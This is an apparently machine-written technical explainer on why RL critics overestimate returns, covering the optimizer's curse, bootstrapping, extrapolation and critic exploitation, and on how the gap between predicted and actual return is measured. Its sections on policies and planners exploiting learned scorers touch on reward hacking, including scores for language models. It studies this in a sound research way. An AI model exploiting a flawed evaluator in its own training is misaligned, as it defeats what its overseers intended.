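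The same effect is known outside machine learning. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, they should expect to be disappointed. Write $\hat a$ for the chosen option. Then

$$Q(\hat a) - Q^\pi(\hat a) \;\ge\; Q(\hat a) - Q^\pi(a^*) \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - Q^\pi(a^*).$$

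The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than $a^*$, and the second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero, so the first difference, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more.

The disappointment, meaning the winning estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, can be much larger than the estimate's excess over the best option's true value. Suppose three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, and their estimates have standard normal errors. The winning estimate averages about 1.22, only 0.22 above the best option's true value. But the decision maker picks the best option just 73% of the time, so the chosen option's true value averages 0.68 and the disappointment averages 0.54. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. For a policy that picks the highest estimate,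 the disappointment is the value gap.

Correlated errors reduce the bias. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is half a point too high on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias is zero. A neural network usually makes similar errors for similar actions, so 100 nearly identical strides give far fewer than 100 independent chances of an overestimate.

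### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

In Q-learning, the critic's target contains the highest estimate at the next state, so selection biases every target upwards. Suppose this adds $b$ to the next state's estimate, on top of any error $e$ already there. The discounted total passes back one step, and the new error is $\gamma(e + b)$. Repeating this gives

$$\gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \gamma^3 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

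A bias of 0.1 per step eventually produces an error of 0.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is only 0.95 after ten rounds and 6.3 after 100. Short episodes also limit the error, because no bias accumulates after the last step.

Thrun and Schwartz saw large overestimates in a simulated robot that earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their correct targets by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1.

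Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that adding a constant error to every value would be harmless, because it wouldn't change the ranking of actions. But in the robot's task, compounding adds more bias to states far from the goal than to states near it. Thrun and Schwartz prove that if every step adds the same bias $b$, Q-learning should fail once the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1+b)$, which is 0.909 for a bias of 0.1. Above that threshold, $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 1, the whole reward for reaching the goal, so the estimates increase with distance from the goal and the robot has a reason to stay away. In their experiments, even the best-performing method failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$.

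Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, varied the discount factor in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. At 0.999, the best possible value at the start is about 181, and the network's estimate was 1,459 too high. At 0.97, the best possible value is about 34, and the estimate was only 3.5 too high. The agent balanced the pole equally well in both cases. If the bias per step had been the same, the formula would have given an error of about 47 at 0.97, so the lower discount factor probably reduced the bias per step as well.

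One update adds only a little of this error. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, calculate that for a small learning rate $\beta$ a single update raises the estimate by roughly

$$\beta\,\gamma\,\delta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the bias from the maximum, $\theta$ is the critic's parameters, and the last factor measures how strongly those parameters affect this estimate. If $\beta\lVert\nabla_\theta Q_\theta\rVert^2$ is 0.01, each update adds only 1% of the target's bias to the estimate, but training runs for hundreds of thousands of updates.

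### Why an actor trained by gradients overestimates too

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same bias appears in actor-critic methods, even though these methods never compute a maximum over actions. Instead, the actor takes small steps in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

The proof compares two updates of the same small length from the same policy $\pi$. One follows the gradient of the critic's estimate, as in real training, and produces $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows during training, and produces $\pi_{\text{true}}$.

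1. According to the critic, $\pi_{\text{approx}}$ is at least as good as $\pi_{\text{true}}$, because it moved in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest.
2. According to the true value, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is at least as good as $\pi_{\text{approx}}$, for the same reason.
3. By assumption, the critic's average estimate for $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is no lower than the true value.

Putting these together gives

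$$\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))].$$

The two ends of the chain are the critic's estimate for the updated policy and that policy's true value, so the critic overestimates the policy that training actually produces.

For example, suppose a robot's action consists of stride length and forward lean. Near the current policy, the true value rises by 1 for each unit of stride and doesn't depend on lean. The critic correctly estimates the current policy's value and the effect of stride, but it also adds 1 for each unit of lean. For an update of length 0.1, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ changes only stride, and both the critic's estimate and the true value rise by 0.1. The actual update adds 0.071 of stride and 0.071 of lean, so the critic's estimate rises by 0.141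 while the true value rises by 0.071.

The sign of the critic's error doesn't matter. If the critic wrongly subtracted 1 for each unit of lean, the actor would lean backwards and the estimate would rise by just as much. So slope errors that average zero still push the estimate upwards, as zero-mean errors do when a policy picks the highest of several estimates. The inflation grows with the number of components that have false slopes. With 99 irrelevant components, each with a false slope of 1, the same step raises the estimate by 1.0 but the true value by only 0.01.

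The conditions of the proof are fairly restrictive. The steps must be small because a slope describes a function only nearby. They must have equal length, and Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger assumption if they don't: that the critic's average estimate is exactly right for all policies between the current one and some point in the direction of the true update. If the critic is far too low at $\pi_{\text{true}}$, the third step fails, which leaves room for methods that deliberately lower the estimates. The inequality also allows a gap of zero, for instance when the critic's slope points in the right direction. And $Q^\pi$ here is the value of taking the new policy's action once and then going back to the old policy, so the proof covers a single update and doesn't say how large the gap will become. (In practice, Fujimoto and colleagues found clear overestimation in two simulated walking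 and hopping robots.)

A critic trained to have small errors can still have the wrong slope with respect to the action $a$. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000a)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) warns that a low temporal-difference error does not ensure that a critic guides the actor well, and proposes training the critic on its slope with respect to actions as well as on its values.

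### Actions outside the data

The gradient can also move the actor from ordinary actions to ones unlike any in the critic's training data, where the errors may be much larger than the modest ones discussed so far. This process resembles the search for an *adversarial example*, an input altered so that a network misjudges it. An attacker can find one for an image classifier by holding the network fixed and following the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. The actor's update likewise follows the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the action. Unlike the attack, the update isn't aimed at causing errors, but it favours actions with higher estimates whether or not they are actually better.

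*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of using a critic to improve a policy's actions. One is best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ actions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest estimate, so it can only return actions that the policy would propose. Another follows a gradient that the paper describes as ill-formed. Following this gradient led to even higher estimates than best-of-$N$, but the agent performed poorly, and its actions were farther from the dataset than those of any other gradient method tested.

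The same thing happens in a one-dimensional example from *RAMBO-RL* (2022), where the recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A policy trained inside a learned model of the environment settled on an action close to 1, and its estimated value was far too high.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this *extrapolation error* and gives three causes. The data may contain nothing close to the action being evaluated. When outcomes are random, the data may contain too few examples to represent their probabilities. Even with enough data, the critic may fit poorly on the states and actions the current policy visits, because training weights each transition by how common it is in the dataset. The error becomes an overestimate on average because the actor favours actions where the error happens to be positive, not because any of these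 causes makes it positive.

Their experiment used a simulated one-legged hopper and two agents with the same learning algorithm. One agent acted, and both learned from everything it recorded. The passive agent did much worse in every trial and its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. Neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the difference, since both were identical. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried that action and recorded the result, but nobody tried the other actions that the passive agent overrated. Expert data did not help either. A passive agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon learned to prefer actions that the expert would not have taken.

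Levine and colleagues support this explanation by noting that if the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, no action is outside the data, and ordinary actor-critic methods can do very well offline. They also cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned offline to grasp objects with real robots from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

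Extrapolation and bootstrapping can feed each other. Imagine a task with one state, where every reward is 0 and so every true value is 0. The data contain only action A, but the critic's estimate for an unrecorded action B is one point higher, so the policy chooses B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for A is 0.99 times the estimate for B. What follows depends on how the critic generalises:

- In a table of values, learning about A leaves B's estimate at 1. The estimate for A settles at 0.99.
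- In a neural network, the same parameters produce both estimates, so raising A may raise B too. If B stays one point ahead, A settles at 99.
- If B instead stays 2% ahead of A, each round multiplies the estimate by about 1.01, and it grows without limit.

In a real task, the rising estimates also make states that lead to the overrated action look valuable, so the actor learns to move towards them. In offline training, the policy collects no new data that could correct the estimates, so this feedback loop continues.

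### Inflation from noise and exploitation of errors

The effects described so far all produce a positive value gap, but a gap does not always harm the policy. Suppose the candidate actions' true values and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences in value, so the chosen action is worth, on average, half of what the critic predicts. Searching through more candidates widens the gap, but it also finds better actions on average.

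Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a trap whose true value is −5 but whose estimate from the critic is 10. The table gives the averages for the action with the highest estimate.

| Candidates searched | Predicted, noise only | Actual, noise only | Predicted, with traps | Actual, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
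| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The traps hardly matter with ten candidates, because the search rarely finds one, but with 10,000 it almost always does, and the critic then gives its highest estimate to one of the worst actions. This is critic exploitation, and it gets worse with *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard the search pushes the estimate up, whether by trying more candidates or taking more gradient steps. Noise alone also makes the estimate too high, but the chosen action's actual value still rises as the search widens.

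Theories of overestimation often cover only noise in the critic's estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, derives upper bounds by assuming that the critic's uncertainty is sub-Gaussian, so extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. For $n$ zero-mean sub-Gaussian errors with scale $\sigma$, the expected value of the largest is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or about 3.0 for 100 actions when $\sigma = 1$. But a critic can also be confidently wrong about actions it has never seen. The centre of its distribution is then wrong, and a bound on the spread around that centre does not limit the error.

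When Bohlinger and Peters searched for a better robot body without the penalty for straying, the results looked like the columns with traps, and the collected reward collapsed on all three robots they tried. They found that the critic did not simply overestimate unusual bodies, since its predictions and the reward both fell smoothly as designs moved further from the standard body. They conclude that the search exploited particular regions of a design space with hundreds of dimensions. Testing a handful of randomly chosen unusual bodies would probably have missed those regions and made the critic look reliable.

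### Why zero average error is not enough

A critic trained by least squares can easily have errors that average zero over its data, even with the traps present. The traps raise the average error across candidates by only 0.015, so lowering every other estimate by about 0.015 brings the average to zero and leaves the table almost unchanged.

van Hasselt and colleagues prove a stronger version for a single state. Suppose all $m$ actions have the same true value $V$, the errors sum to exactly zero, and the mean squared error is $C$. Then

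$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and a critic's errors across them average to zero with a mean squared error of 1. The highest estimate is then at least a third of a point too high. This overestimate is smallest when nine estimates are a third of a point too high and one is 3 points too low. The bound holds even if the errors are not random or independent.

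They also show that overestimation occurs even when the data are exact. They gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a slightly different set of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through every data point but strayed further from the true values between them, which made the overestimation worse.

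When the policy moves to different states, the average over the data also uses the wrong weights. Applying the Bellman equation with errors repeatedly, as Fujimoto and colleagues do, gives

$$Q(s_0,a_0) - Q^\pi(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The value gap is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's own path. Suppose the Bellman error is −0.01 on 99% of the transitions in a dataset and +0.99 on the remaining 1%. The average error is zero, but if the policy learns to stay among the 1%, the gap approaches 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

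Giving those transitions more weight in training would help here, because the dataset contains them. Reweighting can still fail when the policy's likely actions are missing from the data, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out. New data from the current policy can bring the average error for that policy back to zero, but the next actor update moves the policy towards actions whose errors are still positive.

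## How is the gap between predicted and actual return measured?

Anyone who can run the policy can measure its value gap directly. The policy and the critic both change with every update, so the measurement needs copies of both saved at the same point in training.

### The rollout procedure

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, so that neither learns from the test.
2. Choose the start states.
3. In each start state $s$, let the policy choose an action $a$, and record the critic's prediction $Q(s,a)$.
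4. Take that action, then let the same policy make every later choice until the episode ends. Record all the rewards.
5. Add up the rewards, discounting them by the factor $\gamma$ that the critic used in training. The first reward after the start state counts in full, even if that state comes from the middle of a longer episode.
6. Subtract each return from its prediction and average the differences. This average is the estimated value gap.
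7. Report the gap with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of rollouts.

Suppose the toy robot's three-metre track is now slippery, so that the robot sometimes falls at the end of a one-metre stride. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic predicts 2.6 at the start of the track and 1.8 at the one-metre mark. Five rollouts might go like this:

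| Start | Predicted | Rewards | Discounted return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.6 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71 | −0.11 |
| 0 m | 2.6 | 1, 1, fall | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 0 m | 2.6 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71 | −0.11 |
| 1 m | 1.8 | 1, 1 | 1.90 | −0.10 |
| 1 m | 1.8 | 1, fall | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The differences average 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the standard error is $0.47/\sqrt{5} = 0.21$ and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.82. Five rollouts are therefore too few to show whether this critic overestimates or underestimates return. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 550 rollouts.

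The standard error covers only randomness in the rollouts. It doesn't cover randomness in training, where a different random seed would produce a different critic with a different gap. The formula also assumes that the differences are independent. When hundreds of differences come from one long episode, they are not independent, because a single fall lowers the returns from all the states shortly before it. In that case it is safer to average the differences within each episode and compute the standard error from the episode averages.

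Returns calculated from rewards in the replay buffer are not a reliable substitute for fresh rollouts, because they come from earlier policies. Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2021), in *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*, compared stored returns with returns from fresh rollouts for a simulated walker and a simulated hopper, and found that the stored returns were lower. Subtracting them from the critic's predictions would have exaggerated the overestimation.

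### Choices that change the answer

Start states can come from three places. Starting where the environment normally starts gives the gap for whole episodes. Starting from states in the replay buffer tests the critic on situations that earlier policies reached, including some that the current policy never visits. This requires a simulator that can restore any saved state, since it is hard to put a physical robot back into mid-stride. The third option is to run the current policy and compare prediction with return at every state along the way.

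The predictions and the returns must start from the same states, whichever states one chooses. On the dry track, a perfect critic predicts 2.71 at the start, 1.9 at one metre and 1 at two metres, which averages 1.87. If someone compares that average with the return from the start alone, 2.71, the perfect critic appears to be 0.84 too low.

Time limits cause a similar error. Many simulated tasks stop after 1,000 steps although nothing in the task ends there, and designers often train the critic to predict as if the episode continued. Suppose a policy earns 1 point on every step and $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct prediction is 100 at every step. The measured return is almost exactly 100 from the first step, but only 63.4 from 100 steps before the limit and 9.6 from ten steps before it. Averaged over all 1,000 steps, a critic that correctly predicts 100 appears to overestimate by 9.9.

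When Kuznetsov and Filchenkov stored returns for use in training, they had to deal with late states having fewer rewards ahead of them before the time limit than early ones. They run the policy for extra steps past the limit so that both have the same number. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than about 460 steps away make up less than 1% of the total weight, while at $\gamma = 0.999$ the equivalent distance is about 4,600 steps. Adding the critic's own prediction at the cutoff would take less computation, but the "actual" return would then contain some of the error that the test is meant to find.

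The most misleading mistake is probably to compare a critic's prediction with a paper's headline score, which is often the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode. A policy that earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps scores 1,000 on that measure, while a perfect critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ predicts 100. The gap of −900 looks like extreme underestimation. The mistake can also hide real overestimation, because a critic that predicted 300, three times the correct value, would still appear to be 700 too low. If the policy instead loses 1 point per step, the score is −1,000, the correct prediction is −100 and the false gap is +900. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the undiscounted sum for its learning curves and the discounted return to measure the critic's error.

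Some critics predict more than reward. Soft actor-critic's bonus for varied choices is also part of its critic's target, which Kuznetsov and colleagues write as

$$r + \gamma\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\,\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The prediction for an action therefore includes the bonuses for all later actions, though not for the action itself. The return that matches it is

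$$r_0 + \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t\left[\,r_t - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\right].$$

The entropy bonus can be negative because, with continuous actions, $\pi(a|s)$ is a probability density, which can be greater than 1 and so have a positive logarithm. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that implementations usually adjust $\alpha$ until the average of $-\log\pi$ equals minus the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six motors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bonus then averages −0.3 per step, or a discounted total of about −30 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the tester counted only rewards, a perfect critic's predictions would look about 30 points too low.

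If the training code multiplies every reward by 0.1, the tester must do the same to the recorded rewards before discounting them. Some code instead divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which changes during training. The critic has then learned from rewards on several scales, so an exact conversion may not exist.

The rollouts must also use the policy whose value the critic estimates. In Jueng's grid world, the correct value at the start is the return from always making the best move. The agent's random moves during training lower its return, so correct values would look too optimistic compared with the training returns. Soft actor-critic can produce the opposite error. Its critic estimates the value of a policy that samples its actions, but many evaluations turn off this randomness, which often raises the return and makes the critic look too pessimistic.

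### The measurements of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues used a well-known version of this test and found that the critic overestimated returns for two simulated robots, a hopper and a walker. They trained DDPG, then a leading actor-critic method, for a million steps on each robot. As training went on, they averaged the critic's predictions over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes, each following the current policy from a state in the replay buffer.

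The 10,000 states and the 1,000 starting points don't have to be the same. If both are drawn at random from the buffer, using different states adds some noise to the gap but doesn't bias it. The bigger drawback is the amount of simulation required. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, one measurement would take a million steps, as many as the whole training run.

Fujimoto and colleagues used the same test to compare remedies. An actor-critic version of Double DQN, a correction designed for discrete actions, overestimated about as much as DDPG, but training on the lower of two critics' predictions greatly reduced the gap. In 2021, Kuznetsov and Filchenkov repeated the test every 5,000 steps during the first 100,000 steps of training. They found that Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, which trains on the lower of two predictions, still overestimated on both robots.

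In offline learning the gaps can be far larger. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed a method that lowers the critic's predictions for actions outside the data. They measured the gap on three fixed datasets of hopper recordings by averaging the critic's predictions over the states in each dataset and subtracting the policy's actual discounted return. They did the same for critics that took the lowest of two or twenty predictions, and for BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

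| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.20 | 3.71 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.93 | 15.00 million | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| hopper-medium | −7.48 | 26.03 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |

Conservative Q-learning was the only method whose predictions fell below the actual return on all three datasets. The lower-of-two rule, which had worked well online, overestimated the return by millions or more. At a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 3.71 million would require about 37,000 points on every step, but the hopper earns only a few.

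No plausible error in the protocol could produce gaps that large, but one could distort the small gaps. Comparing returns with predictions averaged over dataset states is fair only if the returns start from the same kind of state, and a mismatch could plausibly shift a gap of −7.48 by several points. Each column also describes a different policy, because each method trained its own. On hopper-medium, BEAR's gap was the closest to zero, but its policy scored 47.6 on the benchmark's scale, below the conservative method's 58.0.

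These figures describe how particular methods from 2018 and 2020 behaved, so they do not show what a current critic will do. The test has changed little since then, although later work reports more than one average.

### Mean gap, normalised gap, spread and calibration

The mean gap is in units of discounted reward, so it is hard to judge alone. A gap of −43.20 is small for a policy whose return is 400 and enormous for one whose return is 50. Returns also grow as a policy learns, which makes it hard to compare gaps from different stages of training. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the current policy's average return:

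$$\text{normalised gap} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)}{\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]\right|}$$

If the gap is 20 early in training, when the average return is 50, the normalised gap is 0.4. If the gap later doubles to 40 while the return rises to 400, the normalised gap falls to 0.1. The ratio becomes unstable when the average return is close to zero, which can happen when rewards and penalties nearly cancel. The ratio also changes if designers add a constant to the reward. In a task that never ends, adding 1 point to every step at $\gamma = 0.99$ raises every return by 100. If the critic learned the new reward with the same errors, the gap would stay the same, but the normalised gap would shrink if returns were already positive.

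Positive and negative errors can cancel out in either average, so Chen and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the error. They argue that this spread matters as much as the mean, citing van Hasselt and colleagues' point that a uniform error can be harmless.

To measure both, they ran the current policy from random initial states and compared the predicted return with the discounted return at every state and action visited. Their main test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and updated the critics 20 times per environment step, compared with once in standard soft actor-critic. At that rate, soft actor-critic's mean gap fluctuated, its errors varied widely from state to state, and it learned poorly. Averaging an ensemble of critics reduced the spread and gave much better policies. Their own method, REDQ, trains ten critics and computes each target from the lower prediction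 of a randomly chosen pair. It underestimated returns by a small, nearly constant amount, with a spread close to zero for most of training, and it performed best. *Smart Sampling* (2024) used the same two measures and aimed to bring both close to zero.

This spread has two weaknesses. First, it reflects luck as well as the critic's error. In the slippery-track example, the first three rollouts start from the same state with the same prediction, but their differences are −0.11, 0.70 and −0.11, depending only on whether the robot fell. To separate luck from error, one can average the returns of several rollouts from the same state and action before computing the spread.

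Secondly, the spread describes errors only across the actions the policy took, whereas the policy's choice depends on errors across all the actions available in a single state. An error that varies between states but is the same for every action within a state produces a large spread without affecting the current choice. Conversely, the spread can be small even when the critic has a very large error on an action the policy hasn't tried.

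Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the critic's error in a toy problem with one state and actions between −1 and 1, where they could compute the true values. They recorded the mean and variance of the error over the whole range of actions and averaged the results over 100 training runs, leaving out the most extreme results. Both the mean and the variance correlated well with how close the chosen action was to the best one. This method is impractical for a real robot because nobody knows the true values, and testing every action in every state would take far too many rollouts.

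A calibration plot shows errors that an average can hide. Each point is a start state, with the critic's prediction on the horizontal axis and the actual return on the vertical axis. A perfect critic's points lie around the diagonal. Suppose the critic predicts 20, 50 and 80 for three equally large groups of states whose returns average 30, 50 and 70. The mean gap is zero, but the plot shows that the critic's predictions are too low for poor states and too high for good ones. A cluster of points far below the diagonal shows where the critic greatly overestimates the return, even if the cluster is too small to change the average much.

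Single returns are noisy, so it helps to group states by predicted return and plot each group's average actual return. Grouping by actual return instead creates a false pattern. The highest returns include many lucky rollouts and the lowest include many unlucky ones, so even a perfect critic appears to underestimate high returns and overestimate low ones.

### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report the check

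Recent papers differ in how they report the gap. Some omit it and instead compare the policy's performance with and without a correction for overestimation. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* does this for a correction that discards the highest values from the critic's target. Removing the correction made the final policy and the whole learning curve substantially worse. This result shows that the correction matters but does not measure how far the critic overestimated, since the correction might also help for other reasons, such as steadier targets.

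Other papers still report predicted minus actual return, as the 2020 table did. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for five tasks on a real robot arm, where a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The gaps were between +0.019 and +0.114 for the standard method. The paper's method lowers the critic's targets for the actions that led up to a takeover, and its gaps were between −0.152 and −0.042.

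However, the returns came from successful episodes in which a person had helped. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time and success pays 1 point, a correct prediction is 0.6 before discounting. The return on the successful episodes alone is 1, so a correct prediction appears 0.4 too low. Human help also raises the return above what the policy would earn by itself. Both effects lower the measured gap, so the standard critic probably overestimated by more than was measured, and the negative gaps don't establish that the other critic was too pessimistic about the policy acting alone.

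Work on planning applies the test to a learned model of the environment as well as to a critic. In their work on TD-M(PC)², Lin et al. (2025) found that an earlier planner, TD-MPC2, overestimates values. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) cites that result as a reason to penalise uncertain predictions in its planner. At every step, this planner takes five candidate action sequences from a policy, improves each with one gradient step through the learned model, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return.

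Spieler and Behnke also tested the planner without the penalty on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing a two-link pendulum upright. Over three training seeds, with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. They take this as a sign that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", and suggest that short predictions and replanning at every step keep errors small. Their plot shows the actual return minus the predicted return, so overestimation would appear as a negative number. They also plot the two returns for five individual episodes, which is close to a calibration plot, but five points are too few to show a pattern.

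The evidence covers one task, on which the planner scored an average of only 147 out of a possible 1,000. A small gap between predicted and actual return is easier to achieve when returns are low, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that the learned models may be less accurate in other environments.

The opposite approach is to study a single state thoroughly. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained policies to bid in a series of five auctions against a rival who always bid 5. The highest bidder won each auction and paid its bid, but the policy received the value of what it had won only at the end of the series. Several actor-critic runs improved for a while and then collapsed to almost no reward. To find out why, the researchers reran one, saved the policy and critic shortly before the point where the original had collapsed, and examined a state with two auctions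 left.

They calculated the result of the first auction exactly from the rules. For the second, they sampled 50,000 bids from the saved policy and averaged the outcomes, an approach that also works for a language model's half-finished answer. After losing the first auction, the continuation was worth 10.013, with a standard error of about 0.0011. The critic valued it at 0.00085. (The discount factor was 1, so no discounting was needed.)

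The critic's error was larger for winning the first auction than for losing it. After a win, the continuation was worth about 20, and the critic put that near zero as well. Bidding just over 5 to win was therefore worth about $20 - 5 = 15$, against 10 for losing, but the critic's estimates implied about −5 for winning and 0 for losing. The errors of 20 and 10 points differed by 10, more than the 5 points between the two bids' true values, so the critic ranked the bids in the wrong order and the actor's updates favoured losing. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald describe this as consistent with the collapse they had observed. They examined one state at one checkpoint, and the rerun did not reproduce the original run exactly, so how often such reversals occur is unknown.

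## When does a gap mean that the policy is exploiting the critic?

The difference between the critic's two errors misled the actor in the auction. A critic's estimates can be far too high without doing harm, or right on average and still lead to bad choices, so the size of the gap isn't enough to tell whether a policy is exploiting its critic.

### A constant offset and a ranking error

Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, whose true values are 10 and 6. The table shows how two critics might estimate these values.

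| Critic | Left | Right | Average error | Action chosen | True value of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant | 110 | 106 | +100 | Left | 10 |
| Errors cancel out | 7 | 9 | 0 | Right | 6 |

The critic that adds a constant scores every action 100 points too high but still ranks the best one first. The other critic's errors average zero, but a policy that follows it loses 4 points. A critic ranks two actions in the wrong order only if its errors on them differ by more than their true values do. The second critic's errors of −3 and +3 differ by 6, while the true values differ by 4.

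*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about scores for language models. If a score equals the true reward plus a constant, picking the highest-scoring of many outputs cannot systematically lower quality. This holds only if the constant is the same for everything the policy compares. If a critic adds 100 in one state and nothing in another, then with a discount factor of 0.9, bootstrapping makes any action that leads to the first state look about 90 points better.

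Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, work out how much harm unequal errors can do. Their simulated robots draw 256 variations on a plan, score each one, and act on an average that gives higher-scoring plans more weight. (The scorer adds up rewards predicted by a network that learned from preference labels, and it plays the critic's part here.) Let $w_i$ be the weight on plan $i$, scaled so that the weights average 1, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the $N$ plans. The gain is how much better the weighted plans are than the plain average of all of them. Then

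$$\left|\text{predicted gain} - \text{true gain}\right| \;\le\; \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

An error common to all the plans doesn't change $\sigma_e$, so it has no effect. The square root measures how selective the search is. It is 0 if every plan has the same weight, 1 if the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best half, and about 16 if it picks the single best of 256. With $\sigma_e = 0.1$, the predicted gain can be wrong by at most 0.1 when the planner uses the best half, but by as much as 1.6 when it picks only the best plan.

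A critic can predict returns well and still be wrong about the differences between actions. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this in a simulated fire that eight agents fight together, each with 20 possible actions per step. Four trained critics explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return. To check single actions, Moghaddasi saved moments of a fire, tried each of one agent's 20 actions from there, and ran the fire to its end under the same random events. The critics' estimates of how far an action differed from the agent's average action were 9 to 42 times too large. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. It is still unknown whether those rankings were wrong, because even 256 replays per action left too much noise to establish the correct order.

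A scorer's accuracy on stored data can overstate or understate its accuracy on the actions a planner proposes. In Bakshi and Bose's task of opening a drawer with a robot arm, the scorer agreed with 88% of the labels held back from its training, but its scores on the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. For a simulated hopper, the scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A useful test therefore measures the scorer's accuracy on the actions the optimiser chooses among.

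A critic's ranking can be useful even if it is unreliable for some actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic ordered only 57% of pairs of candidate actions correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. It was right for 53% of pairs with similar values and 71% of pairs in the quarter with the largest differences. Choosing among four candidates by the critic's values still raised the agent's success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% with a majority vote.

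### Splitting a predicted gain

When the critic's prediction rises between two checkpoints, part of the rise may be real. Write $P_0$ and $A_0$ for predicted and actual return at the earlier checkpoint, and $P_1$ and $A_1$ at the later one. Then

$$P_1 - P_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + \left[(P_1 - A_1) - (P_0 - A_0)\right].$$

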